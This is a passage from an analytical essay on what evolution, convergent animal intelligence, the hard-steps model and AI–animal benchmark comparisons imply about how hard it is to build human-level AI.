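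Engineers trying to build a machine that can do what educated people do can draw on the knowledge that culture has accumulated. They don't have to rediscover calculus, just as a student doesn't. But models learn from far more language than people do. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, while a common estimate is that a 13-year-old has heard at most about 100 million words, so the model took in something like 100,000 times as much language. A child also learns from objects and people, so this is not a like-for-like comparison, but it suggests that the model learned less efficiently and that the amount of text made up for this.

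Inherited culture can also hide how difficult it still is to build general intelligence. A student who solves an equation with a textbook method has shown less ability than the person who invented the method, although their answers are identical. Similarly, a model's good answers may reflect its own ability or the work of the people it learned from. It is therefore risky to infer from such answers that enlarging a model has recreated whatever allowed people to create culture.

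Henrich also argues that inventions come mostly from many people combining each other's ideas, so a larger and better-connected population invents more and forgets less. His best-known case is Tasmania, where he thinks people lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, although other researchers dispute that account. If he is right, a million copies of one model may invent less than expected for their number, because they all start with the same knowledge and habits. Developers could make the copies more like a population by giving them different training and letting them exchange results, but that would take further work of a different kind from building a better individual mind.

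Inherited culture makes it easier for an AI to match what people already know how to do, but hides how hard it is to add to that knowledge. One way to distinguish the two abilities would be to train a model only on text from before a major discovery, then see whether it could make the discovery. The experimenters would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data and their prompts, since even a well-chosen question can reveal much of the answer.

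## What evolution's success says about the difficulty of engineering

Natural selection, the only process known to have produced a human-level mind, got from single cells to people without a plan. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should succeed too. Their argument depends on how lucky evolution was. Unlike the argument from animals, it does not depend on whether human thought differs from animal thought in degree or in kind.

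The roboticist Hans Moravec has put forward versions of it since 1976. He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aircraft. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the second premise into smaller claims and call the result the argument from problem difficulty:

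1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it is not hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

They accept line 1 and are willing to grant line 4. Line 3 assumes that engineers are good at finding designs, and they note that evidence for this must come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. They add that someone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument, because that person would already expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

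Most of their paper is about line 2, even though it sounds obvious. They contrast two possibilities, and line 1 is true in both. There may be a smooth path of small improvements from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, in which case most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Or workable designs may be so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does.

### Why our own existence proves so little

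A telephone survey will overestimate average wealth if only wealthy people have telephones. *Observation selection effect*, an entry on the website LessWrong, uses this example to introduce a similar bias, which arises because only worlds with observers are observed. Everyone who has ever wondered whether intelligence evolves easily has lived on a planet where it did evolve. This would be true whether intelligence evolved on every planet with life or on one in a trillion, as long as the universe is big enough for it to evolve at least once.

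Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have evolved on a planet without it. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on such a planet, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. We could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, so finding intelligence on Earth doesn't give us the same evidence.

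The same goes for any lucky event that intelligence requires. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* lists a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and a chemical coincidence that produced the first cells. Whether or not these are rare, every intelligent species will find them in its past if intelligent life needs them.

### Two theories and two assumptions

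Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Suppose there are a billion planets with life, and two theories about how many of them produce intelligence. If the theory Easy is true, one in 10 does, so there are 100 million civilisations. If the theory Rare is true, one in a million does, so there are 1,000. Suppose also that all civilisations are the same size, and that we think the two theories equally likely before considering our own existence.

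The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. If that group is everyone who belongs to a civilisation, then 100% of them live on a planet where intelligence evolved, on both Easy and Rare. Finding yourself on such a planet is therefore equally probable on both theories, so each keeps its probability of 50%.

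The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further rule that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour theories with many observers over theories with few. To apply it, you multiply the probability of each theory by the number of observers in your situation, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. Easy has 100,000 times as many such observers as Rare, so its probability rises from 50% to 99.999%. Even someone who initially thought Rare 1,000 times likelier than Easy would end up thinking Easy 100 times likelier than Rare.

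If SIA is correct, line 2 of the argument is almost certainly true, even without fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people may find this objectionable. In their example, someone accepts SIA but has other evidence making it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve than that it is easy. That person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the evolution of intelligence is not extremely hard. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

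However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Our planet is 4.5 billion years old and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence always arose quickly, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet this old, and an older civilisation might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore favours moderate difficulty, or else some barrier that stops civilisations from spreading.

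SSA's own problem is that its answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes both people and animals, and there are equally many animals under both theories, then a member of the class is 100,000 times more likely to belong to a civilisation under Easy than under Rare. SSA then gives the same answer as SIA. There is no agreed way to decide who belongs in the class, although someone could argue that a squirrel does not because it cannot ask how intelligence evolved.

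Because the dispute is unsettled, relying heavily on our existence alone seems unwise. The history of life provides other evidence, which can be relevant even for someone who accepts SSA and compares only civilisations.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Earthworms are descended from it too. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. The ancestor we share with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about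 100 million years ago, are comparable to apes in some respects.

The intelligence of octopuses and humans is a case of convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. Suppose one theory predicts that 90% of planets with civilisations also have clever animals from a distant lineage, and another predicts 1%. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), finding octopuses on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 90. Observers who find no clever lineage but their own get no such evidence.

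Convergent evolution can only show what was easy to evolve after two lineages separated. As far as anyone knows, the nervous system that octopuses and people inherited evolved only once, and that may have been extraordinarily lucky. Their shared ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in the ancestor of every animal with eyes. The most useful comparison is therefore with a very distant relative, but such relatives also have the least familiar minds, so it is hardest to tell whether they have evolved the same kind of intelligence as people.

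The similarity may also be superficial. A chess program plays better than any person, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by scaling up the same methods. Crow or octopus brains may likewise work in a way that does not extend much further. If so, we can infer little about human intelligence from how easily they evolved.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the step from clever animals to people was hard, because the first species to take the step may stop others from following. People have spread over most of the planet and driven many animals extinct, possibly including their own closest relatives. Even if human-level intelligence evolves easily, the first civilisation on a planet will usually find no equals there. Neanderthals may have been our equals, but their lineage separated from ours too recently for them to count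 as an independent case of such intelligence evolving.

Shulman concludes that octopuses, crows and elephants leave three possibilities open:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are animals with simple nervous systems.
- The step from the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses to the human level is hard.
- The common ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to improve, and observers appear only on planets where that happens.

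The argument from animals is weakest if the step from animal to human intelligence is hard, since someone could then build a machine as clever as a crow and still be far from AGI. If evolution instead got lucky in producing the ancestral nervous system, the argument still holds, but animal-level AI could itself be extremely hard to build. Even then, engineers would have an advantage over evolution, because they can dissect a worm or an insect and study a working design.

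### Brains that evolved separately

New evidence about birds makes convergence more impressive. Mammals process much of what they see and hear in a layered cortex. Birds lack those neat layers, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) reports that anatomists a century ago concluded from this that much of birds' behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten began tracing the connections in birds' brains and comparing them with those in mammals' brains. His work began to change this view, but it left open whether birds and mammals had inherited similar circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately.

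In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues reported that these circuits, which do similar jobs in adult chicks, geckos and mice, form at different times and from different parts of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that the circuits result from convergent evolution, not shared inheritance (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025). In the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, García-Moreno adds that the brain still ties people to other animals through a shared evolutionary history.

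That shared history limits what the finding can show. According to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, birds, reptiles and mammals have kept most of the same types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons. The neurons that excite others have diverged more. So similar circuits seem to have evolved twice, partly from the same components. *Conscious birds* reports that birds have layers and columns like those of a mammal's cortex, but only in sensory areas.

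The results therefore make it less likely that circuits for seeing and hearing evolved by luck. They provide less evidence about reasoning, and none about the step to human intelligence, which no bird has taken. They also don't rule out luck in the evolution of the nervous system that birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor.

### How many lucky steps

The timing of human evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that evolution took nearly all of the Earth's habitable period to produce humans. He proposed that it had to get through one or more hard steps, changes with an expected waiting time longer than that whole period. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes these steps as unlikely to happen in the time available. Life on most planets would never get past them, but all observers live on planets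 where it did.

Suppose that once the earlier steps are complete, step *i* has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening in any one year. If the expected wait is very long, the chance that the step has happened after *t* years is close to λᵢ*t*. For *n* such steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time *t* is close to

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The division by *n*! is there because the steps could fall in *n*! different orders and only one of them counts. The chance of finishing by the end of the habitable window, *T*, is the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. Observers exist only on planets that finish within the window, so we divide the first chance by the second. The λs and the *n*! cancel, which leaves

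chance of finishing by *t*, given success by *T* = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Another way to get the same result is to imagine throwing *n* darts at random at a timeline. The chance that they all land in the first 80% is 0.8ⁿ.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The share would be 80% with one step, 51% with three, about 1% with twenty, and about one in five billion with a hundred.

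Human intelligence could therefore have required seven hard steps but not a hundred, which rules out a long series of very unlikely events spread evenly over the history of life. Ordinary evolution must have been good enough between a few lucky steps. Carter first assumed that the Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years and proposed one or two hard steps. Later estimates of the habitable period are much shorter and allow for more steps, and his estimate has changed accordingly.

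The λs cancel, so we can't infer from the timing of the steps how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares this to picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times for the locks range from 36 seconds to 100 hours. We hear only from people who open all five in time. They report spending very little time on the easiest locks but about 15 to 20 minutes on each of the three hardest. Those times would be much the same even if one of the locks had an expected time of a million years.

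The timing of evolution on Earth also counts against the view that intelligence evolves very easily. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, most observers would live on young planets. Shulman observes that if intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, this would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily, but it did not appear that early.

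### The last six million years

Few of the hard steps, if there were any, are likely to have come after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If there were seven and the last was completed only recently, the other six would be distributed at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The six million years since the lineages separated are about 0.13% of that time, so the chance that at least one of the six fell within them is about 0.8%. With only three steps in all, the chance is about 0.3%. The conclusion is weaker for longer periods. Primates have existed for between 55 and 85 million years, and the chance that a second hard step out of seven came in that time is between 7% and 11%.

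This reasoning does not apply to the last step. People can ask how they evolved only once they are intelligent enough, and by geological standards they will ask almost immediately after that. So if evolving human intelligence was a hard step, it must be recent, however unlikely it was. The model is good evidence against two hard steps since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, but it is no evidence against exactly one.

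Becoming human may have been a hard step for evolution even though it took only six million years, a small part of the history of animals. Those six million years measure only the time since our lineage separated from that of our closest living relatives. If the step was hard, the wait for it began as soon as any animal was in a position to take it. Perhaps hundreds of millions of years passed in which no lineage did, and then one got lucky and took it quickly.

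This step can be hard to imagine, since human brains otherwise look like larger ape brains. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a possible mechanism in which intelligence needs two components. One is easy to evolve and improves gradually. The other is very hard to find, so animals use a crude substitute that works in a narrow range of cases. Eventually the real component appears by luck and replaces the substitute, and the rest of the brain can already use it. The difference would look small from outside, even though evolution had almost no chance of finding it.

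A step that is hard for evolution is hard for engineers only if they have to find it in the same way. If Berwick and Chomsky are right that a single mutation produced grammar, that step would have been hard for evolution, yet recursion is easy to program.

The model leaves out one kind of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets but usually have a design that can't be improved very far. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and keeps out any better one. This would make intelligence rare without making it late. Planets that began with a poor design would never produce observers, and planets that began with a good one would produce them on a normal schedule, so the timing on Earth would look the same whether good designs were common or rare.

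### Perhaps there were no hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that the model is needed. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of about 840 million years. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable.

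There are other reasons why something might seem to have happened only once. Rivals may have evolved and died out without leaving a trace we can recognise. The first species to make the change may also have occupied the niche or destroyed the conditions that made the change possible. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and some of its descendants then filled the air with it. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives.

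Some researchers explain our late arrival by the slow development of the planet. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably met the lower requirement only for the last 400 to 420 million years, about 9% of the Earth's history. If this is why people appeared late, their lateness is not evidence that they were unlikely to evolve. The researchers do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, only to have found a testable alternative.

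A lack of oxygen explains why there were no people two billion years ago, but not why there were none 200 million years ago, when the atmosphere had long been suitable and many kinds of animal had brains and limbs. Watson (2025) makes a similar point in defence of the model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

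Watson agrees, however, that the planet sometimes held life back. In the original model, the expected time of the last of *n* hard steps is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. People appeared at about 0.8, which fits four steps (4/5 = 0.8). He then adds delays during which the next step cannot happen, such as the time between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen in the air. If the delays total Δ years, the expected time of the last step becomes

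(*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

With a delay of 1.5 billion years and a habitable period of 5.7 billion, the best-fitting number of steps falls to between two and three. Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of these steps, which leaves one or two in the distant past. His candidates for those are photosynthesis and the complex cell.

Neither of those has much to do with designing AI, since computers run on electricity and programs don't need cell nuclei. For engineers, the dispute over the distant past matters less than whether the final step was hard, and neither side has much evidence about that. Watson's model includes the emergence of humans as an assumption. Mills and colleagues rely on the finding that most human abilities have precursors in other animals, which leads back to the disagreement over whether humans differ from animals in degree or in kind. Telescopes may eventually show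 whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on other planets, but that would not tell us whether intelligence is common too.

### What it would cost to run evolution again

If evolution was not very lucky, engineers could in principle copy its method. They would simulate a large population of creatures, keep the ones that behave most intelligently, vary them at random and repeat. Nobody would need to understand intelligence for this to work. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing power it would take.

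They begin with nervous systems, since engineers can skip the billions of years that evolution spent on cells. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. They then imagine simulating this many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year, which means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

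The rest of the estimate depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second per neuron, a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million, and more elaborate models take thousands of times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as one unit may need as little as a thousandth of the operations the simple model does. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Their inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ at the low end, but with a range this wide the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

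The fastest supercomputer at the time of the estimates could do 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so even the lowest estimate was a century away. A modern AI chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, and half a million of them working together could do about 10²¹, which is still ten billion times too slow for the lowest estimate.

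The estimate also assumes that simulating one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. If only one planet in ten produces it, engineers should expect to run the simulation about ten times, and if one in a million does, about a million times. The argument about observers therefore affects how much computation engineers should expect to need. If the true figure were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no plausible computer could produce intelligence by simulating evolution.

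Natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence. It selects for surviving offspring, as Paul Christiano emphasised in his argument about chimpanzees, and a cleverer brain may not be worth the extra food or the longer childhood. Much of the selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, give their creatures gradually harder tests, and intervene when progress stalls. They could also test a creature with a few short problems instead of simulating its brain for a lifetime.

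Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude, but they do not know whether by 5, 10 or 25. The requirement could also rise if intelligence evolves only in a realistic world, because engineers would have to simulate the environment that evolution already had, though they think such realism is probably unnecessary. They doubt that the savings would be large enough to make this method work, and rely instead on the more general argument from problem difficulty.

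AI developers have found a more efficient method than random variation. When a neural network makes a mistake, its training program calculates how each adjustable number contributed and changes them all slightly in the direction that would reduce the mistake. Evolution has no equivalent, because mutations occur whether or not they help, and an animal's death doesn't show which gene was responsible. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. A year at 10³¹ operations per second would be about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, hundreds of billions of times more.

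### Flight and other routes

Moravec's comparison with flight is helpful partly because it shows that knowing something is possible, or even that it evolves readily, does not tell engineers when they will manage it. Flight is plainly fairly easy to evolve. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, none of which are our ancestors, so no selection effect biases this evidence. Yet people had always watched birds, and Leonardo da Vinci sketched machines with flapping wings in the 1480s, four centuries before anyone flew a powered aeroplane.

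Engineers made progress on flight when they stopped copying the whole bird. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. In 1799 George Cayley designed an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift and a separate means of propulsion, and a century later the Wright brothers used a petrol engine and propellers. The Wrights got an idea for steering from the way birds twist their wings to balance, but they did not need to reproduce a bird's feathers, muscles or growth from an egg.

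After that, engineers went far beyond anything in nature. An aeroplane first flew faster than sound in 1947, 44 years after the Wrights' first flight. Shulman gives supersonic flight, fire and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but comparatively easy for people. Evolution can only make small changes to creatures that already survive, whereas people can use theory and plan several steps ahead. He treats evolution's achievement as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering, and thinks engineers would likely need much less effort.

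An upper bound on difficulty can be too high to be useful. Evolution also produced bacteria that build copies of themselves out of simple chemicals, and no engineer has yet built one from scratch. Building human-level intelligence could turn out to be more like building aircraft or more like building a bacterium. If it is more like building aircraft, engineers may not have to follow evolution's order. They built airliners without first building a working sparrow, and airliners still lack some of a bird's abilities, such as landing on a branch. AI researchers may likewise reproduce some human abilities before they can match a chimpanzee, in which case animal-level AI would not be a stage on the way to AGI.

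## The order in which machines acquired animal and human abilities

In 1956 a program called Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a difficult work on the foundations of mathematics. Programs did not become good at recognising cats in photographs until about 2012. Animals could recognise each other long before humans could prove theorems, so machines acquired these abilities in the opposite order from evolution. This history is the best reason to doubt the argument from animals, which assumes that engineers would reach animal-level AI on the way to AGI.

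### Why theorems came before cats

In 1979, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

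Hans Moravec explained this order by how long ago each ability evolved. Evolution has been improving the parts of the brain that control sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and they work without our noticing, so seeing and walking feel easy. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, he thought, so people do it slowly and badly and assume that it must be hard. A person needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but the task takes few steps and a computer does it almost instantly. A toddler can pick out a chair at a glance, but finding one in a camera image takes a computer far more computation than the multiplication.

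In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to survive, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do that. He inferred this from how long each took to evolve. By his dates, vertebrates appeared 550 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. About 97% of vertebrate history had therefore passed before anything like an ape existed. Brooks built insect-like robots with no central model of the world, in which simple layers of control, such as one for avoiding obstacles and one for wandering, ran side by side.

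The time evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of how difficult that ability is. Evolution also produced jaws, lungs and immune systems in the same period, and being able to prove theorems never helped an animal have more offspring. As discussed earlier, a hard step can also be very unlikely and still happen quickly. But Brooks had better evidence from engineering, where dealing with chairs was harder for robots than proving theorems was for programs.

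Some of the paradox may arise because people mostly discuss tasks on which humans and machines differ. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as telling whether a light is on, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. The paradox also has exceptions. In 2022 researchers in Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had hiked up a Swiss hill and back in 78 minutes, about as long as a person would take. A year later another Zurich team's autonomous drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. These systems show that machines can move very well, although each did only one thing.

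### The mouse and the cat

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the modern version of Brooks's argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). He pointed out that animals can do many things they haven't had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Much of what an animal can do must therefore come from the way its genes wire its brain.

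The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37). The full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity of about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador concluded that the genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain, which evolution found over hundreds of millions of years and which people and mice largely share. In 2019 he thought AI was far from matching a mouse, but that if engineers did match one, human intelligence might be only a small step further.

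This is close to Richard Sutton's view about squirrels. Zador's calculation supports the claim that the rules are compact, but it does not show how hard it would be to find them or to add whatever people have that mice lack. Nobody has built a machine with all the abilities of a mouse, so the claim about the last step has not been tested.

In October 2024, Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan, and that the leading AI systems had none of these. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, reports that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

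One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone, about as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. LeCun infers that a machine can't learn what a child knows from text. However, children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of those bytes, so the quantity can't be essential. Most of what the eye sees also repeats what it saw a moment earlier, although LeCun argues that this repetition is exactly what makes the world learnable.

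One item on his list, that these systems have less ability to reason than a cat, is hard to maintain now that they solve research-level mathematics. Recent tests give more support to his doubts about their grasp of the physical world.

Other researchers have also ranked machines below animals, as LeCun did. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 which animals and machines on a list they would call intelligent. More of them chose ants than current language models, but more chose language models than amoebas. It is unclear what such a ranking measures, since language models can write programs but can't carry a leaf home, as ants can.

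### Machines in the animal laboratory

Comparative psychologists have spent a century designing tests for subjects that can't follow spoken instructions, and some now give these tests to machines. Animal-AI is a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and boxes. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) begins with tasks that many animals can solve, and suggests that the platform could show whether abilities that occur together in animals occur separately in AI. The organisers of a competition that year adapted 300 tasks, almost all from animal experiments, and kept them secret from the entrants. The tasks form ten levels, from approaching visible food to remembering where food is hidden and using tools.

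*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 30 of the competing programs with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of these tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the programs 0.34. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two simplest levels, which involved finding food and choosing between rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight, although both groups were poor at using tools.

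The children had twice as long for each task to allow for their slower reactions, but the extra time doesn't explain the programs' strangest failures. The programs did much worse at approaching food when the walls, floor and ceiling were an unusual colour, which suggests they relied on irrelevant features of the arena they had trained in. The winning program's developers had rewarded it for gaining height, so it searched for ramps.

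None of those programs was a language model. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena, wrote a short script to turn or move forward, and received a new picture after it ran, with a limit of 30 scripts per task. The models solved some tasks on the first two levels and very few after that, and the children did better overall. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

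Low scores like these are hard to interpret. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends learning from two kinds of mistake that psychologists have made with animals. One is to conclude that an animal lacks an ability when the test has hidden it. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object when an experimenter carried a treat behind a screen in a container, left the treat there and showed them the empty container. Later research found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

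The other mistake is to see an ability that isn't there. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he was picking up cues his owner gave unknowingly. Similarly, some image-recognition programs seem to recognise objects as people do, but fail after changes to the image that no person would notice. Voudouris and colleagues want AI researchers to check whether a test suits the system taking it, and to rule out simpler explanations when the system succeeds.

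By that standard, the language models' scores in the arena partly measured how well they could steer. The models often narrowly missed the food because they couldn't correct a script halfway through, and when they turned right around, they didn't see what they had turned past. The children pressed arrow keys and could watch the screen continuously.

The success of newer models at operating robots still depends heavily on how they control them. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents operate robot arms in 30 tasks, 11 of them adapted from psychology experiments on children or animals. One was based on a study in which rooks dropped stones into water to bring a floating worm within reach, and the robot had to raise a floating ball in the same way. In simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts across all 30 tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 72%. But Claude's success rate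 ranged from 45% to 81% depending only on the kind of commands it could give the robot.

In five of the tasks on a real arm, the success rates were 39% and 57%. Objects slipped from the gripper, and the two cameras sometimes placed the same object up to 1.5 centimetres apart. In a game of Simon Says, the target moved while the agent was working out what to do. The agents were also bad at noticing failure. Claude reported success in 82% of its failed attempts in simulation, and Astra in 71%, although the mistake was usually visible in the last images they had received.

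These scores also overstate the machines' abilities in one respect. Separate software located the objects and helped plan the arm's movements, so it did much of what Moravec considered the hard part. A rook has to do that work with its own eyes and beak. The agents also had videos of the trick with the stones.

Robots did much worse when their programs had to handle both vision and movement. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and all of them succeeded in less than 30% of attempts at each of eight simulated tasks. In one task, which came from Jean Piaget's studies of infants, two upside-down mugs fall onto a surface, one covers a ball, and the robot has to pick up that mug. The best programs succeeded in 0.3% of attempts.

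Guru and colleagues attribute the result to the programs' inability to use past images. That can't be the whole explanation, because a robot that forgot about the ball but always lifted a random mug would be right half the time. The robots must usually have failed to lift either mug, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could remember a hidden object.

AI models have trailed young children in basic vision even on tests that require no movement. In *KidVis* (2026), three children aged six and seven averaged 95 out of 100 on simple visual tasks, while GPT-5 scored 67. *BabyVision* (2026) found in a pilot study that the best model it tested was about 20% behind six-year-olds. Three children are a very small sample, and both papers tested models that have since been replaced.

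Video generators, which produce video from a description or an image, can be strong in one physical ability and weaker in another. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) ranked fourteen of them on whether the objects in their videos continued to exist when hidden and behaved as solid things. MiniMax H3 won every comparison on dropped and colliding objects but ranked only moderately well on hidden ones. The rankings compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how any would compare with an infant.

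### Mathematics, new games and analogies

Machines have advanced much faster in mathematics. Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Whether or not the machine's answers reflect insight, most people could not solve any of these problems.

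ARC-AGI-3 is more like an animal experiment. Its simple games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, much as a cat in a puzzle box has to discover what opens the door. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

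The September figure comes from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. As with the robot commands, the score depends on both the model and how it is connected to the task. On either figure, machines went from almost complete failure to substantial success in six months at learning by exploration, an ability animals had long before humans existed. This is a good reason not to assume that machines' current weaknesses with physical tasks are permanent.

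Tests of analogy bear more directly on the human–animal gap, because Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that relational reasoning is the central difference between people and other animals. In a 2023 study, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 analogy problems using words, stories, letter strings, and number grids modelled on an intelligence test, and it matched or beat college students. In a letter-string problem, for example, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, because the last letter moves on by one.

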